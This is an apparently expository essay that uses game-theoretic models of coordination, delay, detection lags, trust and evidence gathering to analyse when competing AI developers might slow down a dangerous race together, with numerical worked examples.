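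The benefit also depends on what latecomers can see. In *Delay and Learning in Coordination* (Chamley and Zhou, 2022), they learn only whether early investment passed a certain level. If waiting reduces payoffs only slightly, players then coordinate less than if they all had to choose at the same time. A public count of how many developers had slowed could therefore be more useful than an announcement that "enough" had.

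Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026) study a similar choice in *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, without assuming that the noise is tiny. Players must complete a task of uncertain difficulty, and each participant's payoff is the share of players taking part minus the difficulty. Late participants get only a fraction γ of this payoff. With very many players, there is a single threshold for acting early if the noise variance σ² is below 2π (about 6.3). When γ is higher, late participants keep more of the payoff, so fewer players act early.

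For example, suppose the difficulty and the errors in players' readings of it each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If γ is 0.5, players act early when their reading is below about 1.1. If γ is 0.8, they act early only when it is below about 0.5. At a true difficulty of 0.5, about 73 percent of players act early in the first case and 49 percent in the second.

The option to delay raises the players' total payoff if late action is worth little enough or the evidence is accurate enough, but in other cases it lowers the total because too many wait. Players who wait learn the exact difficulty from the number of early participants, and the result depends on Park and colleagues' generous assumption that they then all join whenever this would pay off. Applied to AI developers, this assumption would remove the stag hunt from the second stage. With only a few developers, each would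 also learn much less from the others' choices than if the number of players were unlimited.

In both models, the underlying situation stays the same while players wait. If AI progress accelerates in the meantime, a later slowdown averts less of the damage, so d rises and γ falls. Park and colleagues' model implies that more developers would then slow early. Dasgupta's model implies that this helps only up to a point, because once progress is fast enough, the developers that waited may conclude it is too late to join.

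### When developers can try again

The models above let each developer join a slowdown only once. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) lets players attack a regime, stop and attack again. In the AI version, some developers slow for a while, and if too few join, they resume racing and may try again later. Developers keep receiving private evidence about r. They see whether the race has continued but not how many others slowed.

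The first attempt has a single threshold under the usual condition on the precision of private evidence. If it fails, it becomes common knowledge that r is above a certain level, so every developer knows that the race cannot stop without help from its rivals. This removes the dominance region, so there is always an equilibrium in which nobody slows again.

New private evidence can make another attempt possible by reducing the weight developers give to the earlier failure. Suppose k is 0.3 and developers initially share an estimate that r is 2, with a standard deviation of 1. This is pessimistic, because even a slowdown by everyone would fail if r were above 1. If their first private readings also have a standard deviation of 1, the first attempt succeeds only if r is below about 0.13. After a failure, no second attempt is possible until the error in each developer's accumulated private evidence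 has fallen to about a third of its initial size. A second attempt could then succeed for r up to about 0.43, but everyone continuing to race is also an equilibrium.

A long quiet period can therefore end in a sudden move even though r hasn't changed. The quiet lasts longer if new evidence arrives slowly. An observer who knows r may be able to predict whether a slowdown can ever succeed, but not when developers will attempt one. In the example, later attempts could succeed for r up to nearly 0.7, the limit for very accurate evidence, but never above it.

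The pattern changes if the shared estimate of r starts out more optimistic, at 0 instead of 2. The first attempt would then succeed for r up to about 0.95. If it failed, no amount of further private evidence would lead to another attempt.

Angeletos and colleagues also let the situation change between attempts. A visible change can end a quiet period, and a large enough one can make an attack inevitable. If players can't observe the changes directly, a past failure is weaker evidence about the present, and the model may again have a single outcome if players' new private evidence is precise enough. Accelerating AI progress could have either effect. A developer that saw the danger growing would have reason to discount an earlier failed slowdown, but if its evidence were private, it couldn't be sure that its rivals had done the same. If players also receive signals about the size of past attacks,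 an attack that nearly succeeded can encourage another immediately.

In the model, a failed attempt has no lasting effect on players' payoffs. An AI developer, however, might lose customers or researchers during a failed slowdown and have more to lose by trying again. It might also be unable to change course quickly. *Dynamic coordination with timing frictions* reviews models in which players can revise their choices only at random times, so past choices continue to affect the outcome.

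### Keeping a slowdown going

Developers that have slowed together must also decide repeatedly whether to continue. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) studies two partners who each choose in every period whether to stay or leave. The benefit of cooperating changes from period to period, and each partner sees it with a small private error. Both see what happened in the past, and if either leaves, the partnership ends for good.

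For AI developers, leaving means resuming the race. Let w be the net benefit of slowing for one more period, V the value of being in a joint slowdown at the start of a period, and β (beta) the weight on the next period relative to this one. If both continue, each gets w + βV. A developer that continues while its rival leaves gets w − s, one that leaves while its rival continues gets c, and both get 0 if both leave. With very small errors, the slowdown continues when

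w > (c + s − βV) / 2

If the developers had common knowledge of w and chose the equilibrium that was best for both, the slowdown would continue whenever w exceeded c − βV, and the loss from being left behind, s, would have no effect. When each observes w with a private error, s affects whether the slowdown continues, even though one developer almost never leaves without the other.

The difference can be large. Suppose w is equally likely to take any value from −4 to 6 in each period, β is 0.8, and c and s are 2 and 4 as before. A slowdown then has a 73 percent chance of surviving each period with common knowledge, but only a 39 percent chance with tiny private errors. Raising s from 4 to 5 lowers the 39 percent to 33 percent but doesn't change the 73 percent.

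If developers expect the slowdown to last, V is higher and they are more willing to continue it, which makes it more likely to last. Chassang finds that private errors don't always leave a single equilibrium the way they do in a game played once, though they usually reduce a continuous range of equilibria to a finite number.

Chassang's model draws a new benefit of cooperation each period, whereas accelerating AI progress would push that benefit in one direction. Growing danger would raise w and help sustain a slowdown, but as the end of the race approached, developers would have less future cooperation to protect. In the example, halving β to 0.4 lowers the chance that cooperation survives each period from 39 to 33 percent. The model also leaves out disasters that end the race for everyone, which are central to some dynamic models of AI races.

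## Two dynamic race models with a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two firms facing a shared disaster in two 2026 papers. In both, the most advanced technology determines the risk, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time while safety research catches up. The firms don't know when a disaster will happen, but unlike players in a global game, they have common knowledge of how the risk depends on technology.

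### How far the race goes when each firm sees the other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm's technology advances at a constant speed until the firm stops. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster can happen at hazard rate λ, which never falls as the frontier advances, so one firm stopping alone does not reduce the risk. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning from the technology they have.

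Suppose the firms are level and one of them assumes that its rival will get no further. A little more development would permanently raise its profit by some percentage, but might also cost it everything. It should continue as long as the percentage gain per unit of time is larger than the hazard. The stopping date τR is the first date at which this is no longer true:

growth in profit from a firm's own progress, when the firms are level ≤ λ

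The first version of the paper describes τR as the date when a firm stops if it keeps wrongly believing that its rival is about to stop. Fudenberg and Koh later dropped this wording.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, the frontier never passes τR in any equilibrium. Suppose both firms are still racing at τR. If firm A stops, B sees that its rival will get no further and stops too, so A can bring about a joint stop. If A raced on instead, its best possible outcome would be to pull ahead of a rival that had stopped, and at τR even that is worth less than stopping. As in Gale's investment model, going first is safe because the other player is certain to follow.

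There is also a lower limit, the date at which a monopolist (a firm whose rival never got started) would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, so the last firm still racing has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist.

If we read the rates in one example as annual, progress raises the value of a firm's market by 30 percent a year. A firm that is level with its rival gains another 50 percent a year by taking customers from it. The hazard starts at 20 percent a year and grows continuously at 40 percent a year, so it takes about 3.5 years (τR) to reach 80 percent, the sum of the two gains. A monopolist would stop after about 1.9 years, because a firm that is far ahead has few customers left to take. If the firms always split the market evenly, both times would be about one year.

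Within these limits, the firms stop either together at τR or at different dates before it. A firm may stop early because its rival, then facing a weaker competitor, has less reason to go much further. Competition therefore makes the race more dangerous, but the race still ends if the hazard eventually exceeds the gain from progress.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Now suppose that when one firm stops, its rival learns of it only after a random delay. The detection rate is ω (omega), so the average delay is 1/ω. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to the risk.

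Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with constant rates, which can be read as annual. A firm's own progress raises its profit by α = 50 percent, its rival's progress lowers it by β = 25 percent, and the firms discount the future at r = 10 percent. The hazard is λ = 1, so a disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. Because this hazard exceeds the gain from progress, τR is zero and both firms would do best to stop immediately. Measured in years of current profit, a joint stop is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone against a rival that never stops is worth 0.74.

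Racing forever is an equilibrium if the detection rate is below

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β)

With these numbers, ω̄ is 1/15, which means an average delay of 15 years in a race that is likely to end in disaster within a year or two. At this delay, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of noticing the stop before disaster strikes, but a joint stop is worth so much more than racing that this chance is just enough to justify stopping first. Slow detection is therefore a weak explanation for endless racing when the danger is this extreme and both firms are known to be rational. Stopping together also remains an equilibrium even if detection is slower.

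If detection is faster than ω̄, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping. However, each would rather stop second, because the second to stop ends up slightly ahead. This makes the game a war of attrition, in which both firms lose by continuing but each hopes the other will stop first. With an average delay of one month, outlasting the rival is worth about half a year's profit, but each month that both race costs a firm about 0.6 of a year's profit, so it isn't worth holding out for much longer than a month.

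Faster detection reduces the gain from outlasting a rival but not the downside of continuing to race. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if detection is fast enough and profits and risk meet certain conditions late in the race, the expected amount by which the frontier passes τR is at most of order 1/ω. Halving an already short detection delay therefore roughly halves this bound.

### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

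The results so far assume that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may never stop. Trust is the probability that the rival is rational. It affects two ways of ending the race, and faster detection makes one of them easier and the other harder.

If both firms plan to stop now, each may be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If the rival never stops, waiting for proof saves the firm from being left behind, a gain of 0.44 in the example. If the rival has stopped, waiting only prolongs the danger, a loss of 3.1 if proof takes a year on average but only 0.4 if it takes a month. Faster detection therefore makes waiting more tempting, which makes it harder for the firms to stop together.

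A firm might instead stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows. Faster detection makes this easier, because the firm again risks 0.44 but its gain if the rival is rational rises from 3.5 with a one-year detection delay to 7.9 with a one-month delay. The table gives the trust each plan requires, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Average delay before a firm sees that its rival has stopped | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
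|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |
| 1 month | 52.3% | 5.2% |

If trust is too low to justify stopping together or stopping first, every equilibrium is an endless race and disaster is certain. If trust is high enough to justify stopping together but not stopping first, an immediate joint stop and an endless race are both equilibria. Once trust is high enough to justify stopping first, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. With a one-month delay and 50 percent trust, for example, the chance that they do is at most 0.3 percent.

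Faster detection can therefore make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose trust is about 8.3 percent. When the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 years, the firms can still stop together. When it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for proof is too tempting and stopping first is too risky, so both race until disaster. When it is shorter than seven months, stopping first is worthwhile.

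The required trust is low in this example because racing is so dangerous that a developer loses little by stopping. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, stopping first with a one-year delay would require about 25 percent trust instead of 11 percent. Some trust would be needed even with immediate detection, because the rival may be one that never stops.

The potential loss also depends on the assumption that a firm can never restart. Fudenberg and Koh justify this by the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause in which staff move to safety research and products, and training resumes if rivals don't follow. This kind of pause would put less at risk, but being able to restart would also make a joint pause harder to maintain.

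### Changing speed while safety catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no risk while the frontier is at or below this threshold. Once the frontier is above it, the hazard can grow with the gap between them. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, stopping doesn't remove the risk immediately, because technology already past the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

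Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the first, both firms always race. In the second, called pacing, firms that are level with each other and at the safety threshold advance at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. If both are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long.

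To compare these patterns, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would give endless racing from the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise. As before, α and β are the effects on a firm's profit of its own progress and its rival's. The table shows the three regions, with numbers for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium patterns |
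|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. When avoiding the risk for a short time is worth less than this, both would rather race. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by pacing while its rival races. When avoiding the risk for a short time is worth more to the leader than that growth, it would slow down even if its rival were certain to keep racing.

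In one case in the middle region, the effective hazard is 0.9, the discount rate is 3, and the leader is at the safety threshold with its rival 0.1 behind. If the leader races, its payoff is 0.345 per unit of initial profit. If it paces until the rival catches up and the rival then paces too, its payoff is about 0.370. If the rival keeps racing instead, the leader resumes racing without its lead, and its payoff is 0.340. So whether the leader should slow down depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up.

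A rival in this model either fully matches a slowdown or ignores it, but real rivals may match it only partly. In Gan's model of three laboratories, each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, and if one slows down, the others partly match it. A rule applied to all three would lengthen the final stage of development from 18 months to 69, while restraint by one laboratory would lengthen it much less.

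### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it lets firms that keep to the threshold grow faster. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.45 whenever the frontier is above the threshold, with α and β as before. At g = 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium pattern. At g = 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, so both patterns are equilibria. At g = 0.8, they fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so only pacing is an equilibrium.

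However, faster safety progress doesn't always end the race. If the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, it grows more slowly when safety is close behind. In the example, racing remains an equilibrium at any safety speed if each unit of distance adds less than about 4 to the hazard.

Patience also favours pacing when the hazard rises during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger later. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

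Firms can also threaten to race forever once either cheats, as the countries do in RAND's repeated game. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as joint racing. The threat is credible because, at those hazard levels, racing is a best response to a rival that races.

The threat deters less if cheating stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh introduce a deployment lag L, during which a firm's newest technology is invisible to its rival and affects neither profits nor risk. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, pacing is possible only if L is at most 0.61, a little over half the average time until disaster in a race above the threshold. At a hazard of 0.6, L can be at most 0.09.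 At hazards above 1, pacing is possible with any lag.

Openness about internal systems therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. An outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten the detection lag. In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, because firms are already pacing and need to catch cheating. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can prevent a joint stop, because firms are still racing and may wait for proof that it is safe to stop.

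### What private evidence would add

In the middle region, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as they are for θ from 2.5 to 20 in the two-developer example. Fudenberg and Koh don't determine which one occurs. In the simultaneous game, developers with private evidence raced below θ = 6 and slowed above it, because a developer at the threshold thought its rival had a 50 percent chance of slowing.

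The same test can be roughly applied to the leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If the leader thinks its rival is equally likely to pace or to race after catching up, then with a lead of 0.1 it should slow down when the effective hazard is above about 0.79. At a hazard of 0.9, it needs only about 17 percent confidence that its rival will pace. This switching point for the hazard approaches the lower cutoff of 0.5 as the lead shrinks, because the leader has less to lose, and approaches 1 as the lead becomes very large. Small leads, quick observation and the freedom to speed up again would therefore favour pacing over much of the middle region. This test covers only the leader's decision, and a full global game would also have to derive the 50 percent belief from the firms' evidence.

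The step-by-step argument in the simultaneous game also requires that some evidence be alarming enough to make a developer slow down whatever its rival does. *Racing to Ruin* has no such evidence, because a developer never does better by stopping if its rival is certain to race forever. But if the rival is known to be rational and to stop once it sees the other stop, stopping first is worthwhile when the hazard is high enough. With the annual rates above and an average delay of ten years, racing is best at a hazard below 0.5, stopping first is worthwhile above 0.75, and joint stopping and endless racing are both equilibria in between. If the delay is shorter than five years, this middle range disappears.

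Private evidence would also change the role of trust. Fudenberg and Koh fix the level of trust in advance, and two equilibria remain at intermediate levels. In a global game, the chance that a rational rival slows depends on the evidence it has seen about the danger. Suppose each developer in the simultaneous example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will race whatever the evidence. A developer at the threshold then gives its rival only a 40 percent chance of slowing, and the threshold rises from 6 to about 7.3. If the chance that the rival will race regardless is 50 percent, the threshold is 10. A less trusting developer therefore needs stronger evidence before it slows, but there is still only one equilibrium.

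That result may not hold in a race that unfolds over time, where several equilibria can survive private errors, as in Chassang's model. Firms in such a race can also watch each other's speed. When the hazard is known, a rival's slowdown reveals only its intentions, but if evidence about the hazard were private, the slowdown would also suggest that the rival had seen signs of danger.

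## When rivals' visible actions become shared evidence

Developers can watch one another's releases, hiring, purchases of computing power and share prices. Each partly reflects private evidence, because a developer or investor that has seen signs of danger acts differently from one that hasn't. When the precision of public evidence is fixed, better private evidence leads to a single threshold. But public evidence that comes from people's actions becomes more precise as private evidence improves, and this can bring back both self-fulfilling outcomes.

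### How actions reveal private evidence

Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, start from Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002. Bank deposits and the forward price of the peso deteriorated throughout 2001, and the people deciding whether to withdraw their money followed both closely. The model is the earlier regime-change game with very many players, in which a slowdown succeeds if the share of the frontier that slows, A, is at least r. If σ is the error in private estimates of r and τ the error in a shared public one, the earlier condition for a single threshold becomes

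σ/τ² ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.5

Suppose the public evidence is a blurred view of how many developers are slowing. Its precision follows in three steps.

1. Each developer slows if its estimate of r is below some threshold x*. The share that slows is A = Φ((x* − r)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
2. Everyone sees y = Φ⁻¹(A) + ηε, which is that share on a stretched scale plus a random error. The size of the error is η (eta), and ε is a standard normal draw that is the same for all observers.
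3. Developers know x* and σ, so they can calculate x* − σy, which equals r − ησε. This is a public estimate of r with error τ = ησ.

Halving the private error therefore halves the public error as well. With precise evidence, a small change in r moves many developers across the threshold at once, so even a blurred view of their behaviour reveals r quite accurately. Putting τ = ησ into the condition above shows that there are several equilibria if

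η²σ < 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.4

At η = 1, when half of the frontier is slowing, observers typically see a share anywhere from 16 to 84 percent. Even with this much noise, there are still several equilibria if private estimates of r have an error below about 40 percentage points.

Prices have an even stronger effect. Suppose investors trade an asset that pays r, so that it is worth more the harder the race is to stop. An investor with estimate x buys (x − p)/(γσ²) units at price p, where γ (gamma) measures aversion to risk. Better-informed investors trade more heavily on what they know. If the supply of the asset varies randomly by ηε, supply equals demand at

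p = r − γησ²ε

The public error is now γησ², so halving σ cuts it to a quarter. There are several equilibria if

η²σ³ < 1/(γ²√(2π))

The table compares these cases with a public forecast of fixed quality. It lists σ/τ² for each, and the model has several equilibria when this ratio is above 2.5.

| Private error σ | Fixed forecast, τ = 0.3 | Price, γη = 5 | Observed slowing, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
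| 0.5 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 40 | 10 |

Better private evidence removes the extra equilibria when the shared evidence is a fixed forecast, but creates them when it comes from prices or observed actions. Suppose k, the cost of joining, is 0.3 and private evidence is almost perfect. With a fixed forecast, only the earlier limit of 70 percent for r remains. With prices or observed actions, a slowdown can succeed or fail at any r between 0 and 100 percent.

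Published test results work the same way. If N developers publish their private estimates, the average has an error of σ/√N, so σ/τ² becomes N/σ. With three developers and σ = 0.1, the ratio is 30.

### When the price depends on the race

Shares in a chipmaker are worth less if developers slow down. Angeletos and Werning model this with an asset whose payout falls as more players attack, which here means slowing down. The condition for several equilibria is then η²σ < 1/(γ²√(2π)), and the price can take more than one value. A high price suggests that the race is hard to stop, so fewer developers slow down, profits stay high and the high price is justified. Similarly, a low price can lead more developers to slow down, which reduces profits and justifies the low price.

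Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2005) find in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises* that prices can also affect coordination by changing payoffs. In their model, the interest rate combines investors' evidence, but it also determines what an attack costs and may affect whether the central bank wants to keep defending the currency. The model has several equilibria if high interest rates force the devaluation. It also has several if a loss of reserves forces it, provided that the supply of domestic assets responds strongly enough to the interest rate and random changes in that supply are small. The price of computing power could similarly affect both evidence and payoffs. It would fall if some developers slowed, which would be evidence of a slowdown but would also make racing cheaper for the rest.

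These results depend on how closely the price follows r. If the asset's payout also varies for unrelated reasons, there is a limit to how much the price can reveal about r, and a single threshold returns once private evidence is precise enough. Angeletos and Werning show that this exception doesn't apply when the payout depends on how many players attack. An AI company's share price reflects product sales and interest rates as well as danger, but it also depends on whether the race continues, so it is unclear how much the unrelated variation would help restore a single threshold.

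Another objection is that nobody can observe a choice while it is being made. Angeletos and Werning respond with a version in which some players move early and the rest see a noisy measure of what they did, and the results are similar. The evidence can also be private. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each player has their own noisy view of the margin between A and r, and there are several equilibria if the error in that view is below about 0.4. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) finds the opposite when players start with different beliefs, since a precise enough public signal of others' actions then leaves a single threshold.

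### A policymaker that reveals its own position

*Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policymaker who knows how strong the status quo is and can accept a loss to make attacking it less rewarding. An AI equivalent would be a government that wants the race to continue and threatens to withdraw contracts from developers that slow down. Under the model's assumptions, the government would value the race more if it were harder to stop.

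Suppose that k is 0.3 without intervention, that developers' estimates of r have an error of 10 percentage points, and that intervening costs the government 0.4. In one equilibrium, developers ignore any intervention, so the government never intervenes, and a slowdown succeeds if r is below 70 percent. In another, all developers race if they see the government intervene. A slowdown then succeeds only if r is below 40 percent, where saving the race isn't worth the cost to the government. The government intervenes when r is between 40 and about 52 percent. Above that range, too few developers would slow down to justify intervening.

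An intervention shows that the race is neither very fragile nor very secure. In that range, each developer's best choice depends on how it expects the others to interpret the intervention, so multiple equilibria are possible. This remains true even if each developer observes the intervention with a small private error. If one developer controlled the whole frontier, the multiplicity would disappear because that developer would have nobody to coordinate with.

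Lukyanov compares how well the policymaker does in each equilibrium. With a starting cost of 0.3, equilibria with more forceful interventions can make the policymaker better off only if private errors can exceed about 1.2 in either direction. Evidence would rarely be that poor, since r matters only between 0 and 1.

### What rivals infer from one developer's slowdown

In the earlier example with three equal developers, the threshold was 9 when all chose at once. Suppose instead that developer A knows θ almost exactly and has published a rule to slow once θ passes 4. B and C see A slow, then choose at the same time. For B, slowing now beats racing by 0.6θ − 2 if C slows and by 0.3θ − 3 if C races.

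B learns that θ is above 4. If B's reading was 3, with a standard error of 1, its estimate of θ rises to about 4.5. Since B's reading was evidently too low, there is about a 92 percent chance that C's is higher. B should therefore follow A, even if C slows only at readings above 3.

More precise evidence makes the outcome less certain. Suppose θ is 4.5 and B and C both know this almost exactly. B gains 0.7 by following if C does too but loses 1.65 if C races, so B must be about 70 percent confident that C will follow. The step-by-step argument for racing has to start from values of θ where racing would be best whatever C did. Those values are all below 3.3, and A's slowdown has ruled them out. So B and C may both follow at any reading, or both follow only at readings above 5.5.

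In practice, rivals may have only a news report or satellite images of a data centre as evidence. The last column of the table assumes that B and C see the same report that A has slowed, and that this report is ten times as likely if A has slowed as if A is still racing.

| Error in B's and C's readings | A's slowdown is certain | A's slowdown is only reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both always follow | Both follow above 4.2 |
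| 0.1 | Both always follow, or only above 5.5 | Both follow above 5.5 |

When A's slowdown is certain, the two outcomes coexist if the error in B's and C's readings is below about 0.8. Kyriazis and Lou (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, prove a similar result for a perfectly informed leader whose interests match its followers'. If the followers' own evidence is noisy enough, there is a single, efficient equilibrium in which they copy the leader, but more than one response is reasonable if that evidence is precise.

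When the slowdown is only reported, enough doubt about the report removes the more cooperative outcome. With almost perfect private evidence, that outcome remains possible only if the report is at least about 64 times as likely when the developer has slowed as when it has not. This differs from Angeletos and Werning's result because a report about one developer has a fixed error rate, whereas the share of a large population that slows becomes more informative as private evidence improves.

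### Slowdowns that mislead

A developer may slow for reasons unrelated to danger. Suppose rivals think there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is high. They expect one developer to slow for safety reasons 60 percent of the time if the danger is high and 5 percent of the time if it is low. If the developer slows, they should raise their estimate to 75 percent. But if the developer is a laggard that also has a 40 percent chance of running short of computing power whatever the danger, they should raise their estimate only to about 31 percent.

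A forced slowdown can still affect what rivals do. In the three-developer example, it lowers B's and C's threshold from about 9 to 5.5 even if it reveals nothing about θ, because one fewer rival is racing. This applies only if the third developer stays slow. If it is just waiting for a delivery of chips, it may speed up again when they arrive, leaving B and C to slow down alone.

A leader's slowdown is harder to interpret when it is meant to shape regulation, because the leader wants its rivals to draw a particular conclusion. Suppose A hopes for rules that would restrain B and C, so it slows once θ passes 2 instead of 4. If B and C know this, A's slowdown no longer rules out values of θ at which each should race whatever the other does. If their own readings of θ are precise, they then follow only when θ is above 5.5. If they don't know A's lower threshold, they may follow when θ is 3 and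 end up worse off than if they had raced.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova model a regime and an opposition leader who can each work to shift what citizens observe, and citizens who take that evidence at face value. When the regime is on the verge of collapse, it makes no effort to look strong, while the opposition works to make it look weak. The opposition also distorts more when citizens' evidence is more precise, because more citizens then have readings close to the threshold and a small shift changes more of their decisions. A rival that could bias developers' tests unnoticed would thus have more reason to do so when those tests are precise.

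### Why observation sometimes helps coordination

When rivals could see each move and respond at once, two developers slowed at any θ above 2.5, and three could do so above about 3.3. Observation helped because each developer saw a completed move that its rival could not quickly reverse. But B and C still choose at the same time, so each must guess the other's choice. In Angeletos and Werning's model, developers respond to a shared, noisy signal of choices that themselves depend on the signal. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) notes a similar contrast in earlier work, where fully revealed actions tend to produce one equilibrium in two-player games, while precise but incomplete public signals of actions can produce several.

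*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) shows that noisy observation of reversible plans can also help players cooperate. Two players in a stag hunt each prepare an action, get a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and either go ahead or start again after a short delay. Suppose each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 6 if both play safe, and a rival who normally plays safe prepares to cooperate by mistake once in 100 rounds. If each delay reduces the payoff by 0.1 percent and the signals are almost perfect, waiting for such a mistake is worth about 9.1. That is more than 6, so playing safe is no longer the best response. If each delay reduces the payoff by 5 percent, waiting is worth only about 1.7.

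This works because neither player can act without the other's consent. Kuhle finds that the safe equilibrium returns if either player can force the plans to go ahead without penalty. AI developers are in that position because each can keep racing without its rivals' agreement.

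## Incentives to gather or avoid evidence of self-acceleration

In the models so far, each developer receives evidence either as a private reading of θ or through its rivals' visible actions. But a developer also decides how much evidence to look for. It can leave the effect of AI on its own research unmeasured, measure it and keep the result private, or publish only the results that suit it. Outsiders see no published result in either of the first two cases, though the two have different causes and remedies.

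### When evidence would change nothing

Evidence is worth gathering only if some result would change what the developer does. In the two-developer example, if a developer is certain that its rival will race, it slows down only when θ is above 20. If it already knows that θ is below 20, it will race whatever a test shows, so even a perfect test has no value to it. Evidence about the size of the catastrophe also has no value in Tan's model.

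Suppose θ is 1 with 90 percent probability and 10 with 10 percent probability. Without a test, racing is best whatever the rival does, because the average θ of 1.9 is below 2.5. With a test, a developer that expects its rival to race would still race at θ = 10, because slowing alone would leave it 2 worse off. If the high value were 30, slowing alone would leave it 2 better off. A perfect test would then be worth 10 percent of that, or 0.2.

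Evidence can even make a developer worse off if others can hold it responsible for what it knew. Suppose θ is again 1 or 10, and a developer that finds θ to be 10 and races anyway loses a further 1. The loss might come from a lawsuit, a duty to disclose the finding, or staff who resign over it. If the developer expects its rival to race, testing then lowers its expected payoff by 0.1 even when the test is free, so it is better off not testing.

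A much larger penalty would add little to this incentive. If the penalty were 5, the developer would slow alone after an alarming result and lose 2, so testing would lower its payoff by 0.2 on average. A fine of slightly more than 0.2 for not testing would then be enough to make it take a free test. The penalty for racing would have to exceed 2 to make it slow after an alarming result.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows through AI-accelerated research. Developers can report only the risks they have found, so such a rule could reward them for not looking unless they were also required to test.

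### When rivals also have evidence

Suppose the rival also tests and will slow if θ is 10. A developer that tests can join the slowdown, which is worth 6 more to it than racing, so a perfect test is worth 0.6. The table shows how the value of a perfect test depends on what the developer expects.

| What the developer expects | θ is 1 or 10 | θ is 1 or 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Its rival always races | 0 | 0.2 |
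| Its rival always races, and racing after an alarming result costs 1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Its rival tests too and slows if θ is high | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Liability discourages testing only when the developer expects to race despite an alarming result, because a developer that joins a slowdown faces no penalty.

If θ is either 1 or 10 and testing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.3, the developers face a second stag hunt. Each wants to test if the other will test and act on the result, but not if the other will race regardless. Each developer's average payoff is 0.6 higher if both test than if neither does. A developer must be at least about 63 percent sure that its rival will test and act before testing is worthwhile. If it already knew that θ was 10, it would need only 25 percent confidence to slow. Testing therefore requires more trust than slowing does, and reducing the payoff loss from testing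 narrows the difference.

*Knowing What Others Know* (Hellwig and Veldkamp, 2009) proves a general result of this kind for games with many players. Players who want to do what others do also want to know what others know, and this may lead to several equilibria. When players' choices are substitutes, they prefer to learn different things. *Information Choice Technologies* (Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp, 2012) traces the multiple equilibria to models in which players choose how much public information to observe. A published evaluation is public information in this sense, since it is more useful for predicting rivals if they have read it too.

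### How much precision developers would buy

In *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change* (Szkup and Trevino, 2015), a very large number of small players can pay for more precise private readings before they act. A more precise reading helps a player avoid joining an attempt that fails or staying out of one that succeeds. In the AI version, r is again the share of the frontier that must slow, k is the relative cost of joining, and developers start with a shared estimate of r.

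Extra precision is worth most when the shared estimate is close to the highest r at which a slowdown succeeds, because both mistakes are then likely. When they are two standard deviations apart, it is worth only about 14 percent as much, provided private readings are already much more precise than the shared estimate. Developers that consider a slowdown almost hopeless therefore have little reason to study the question further.

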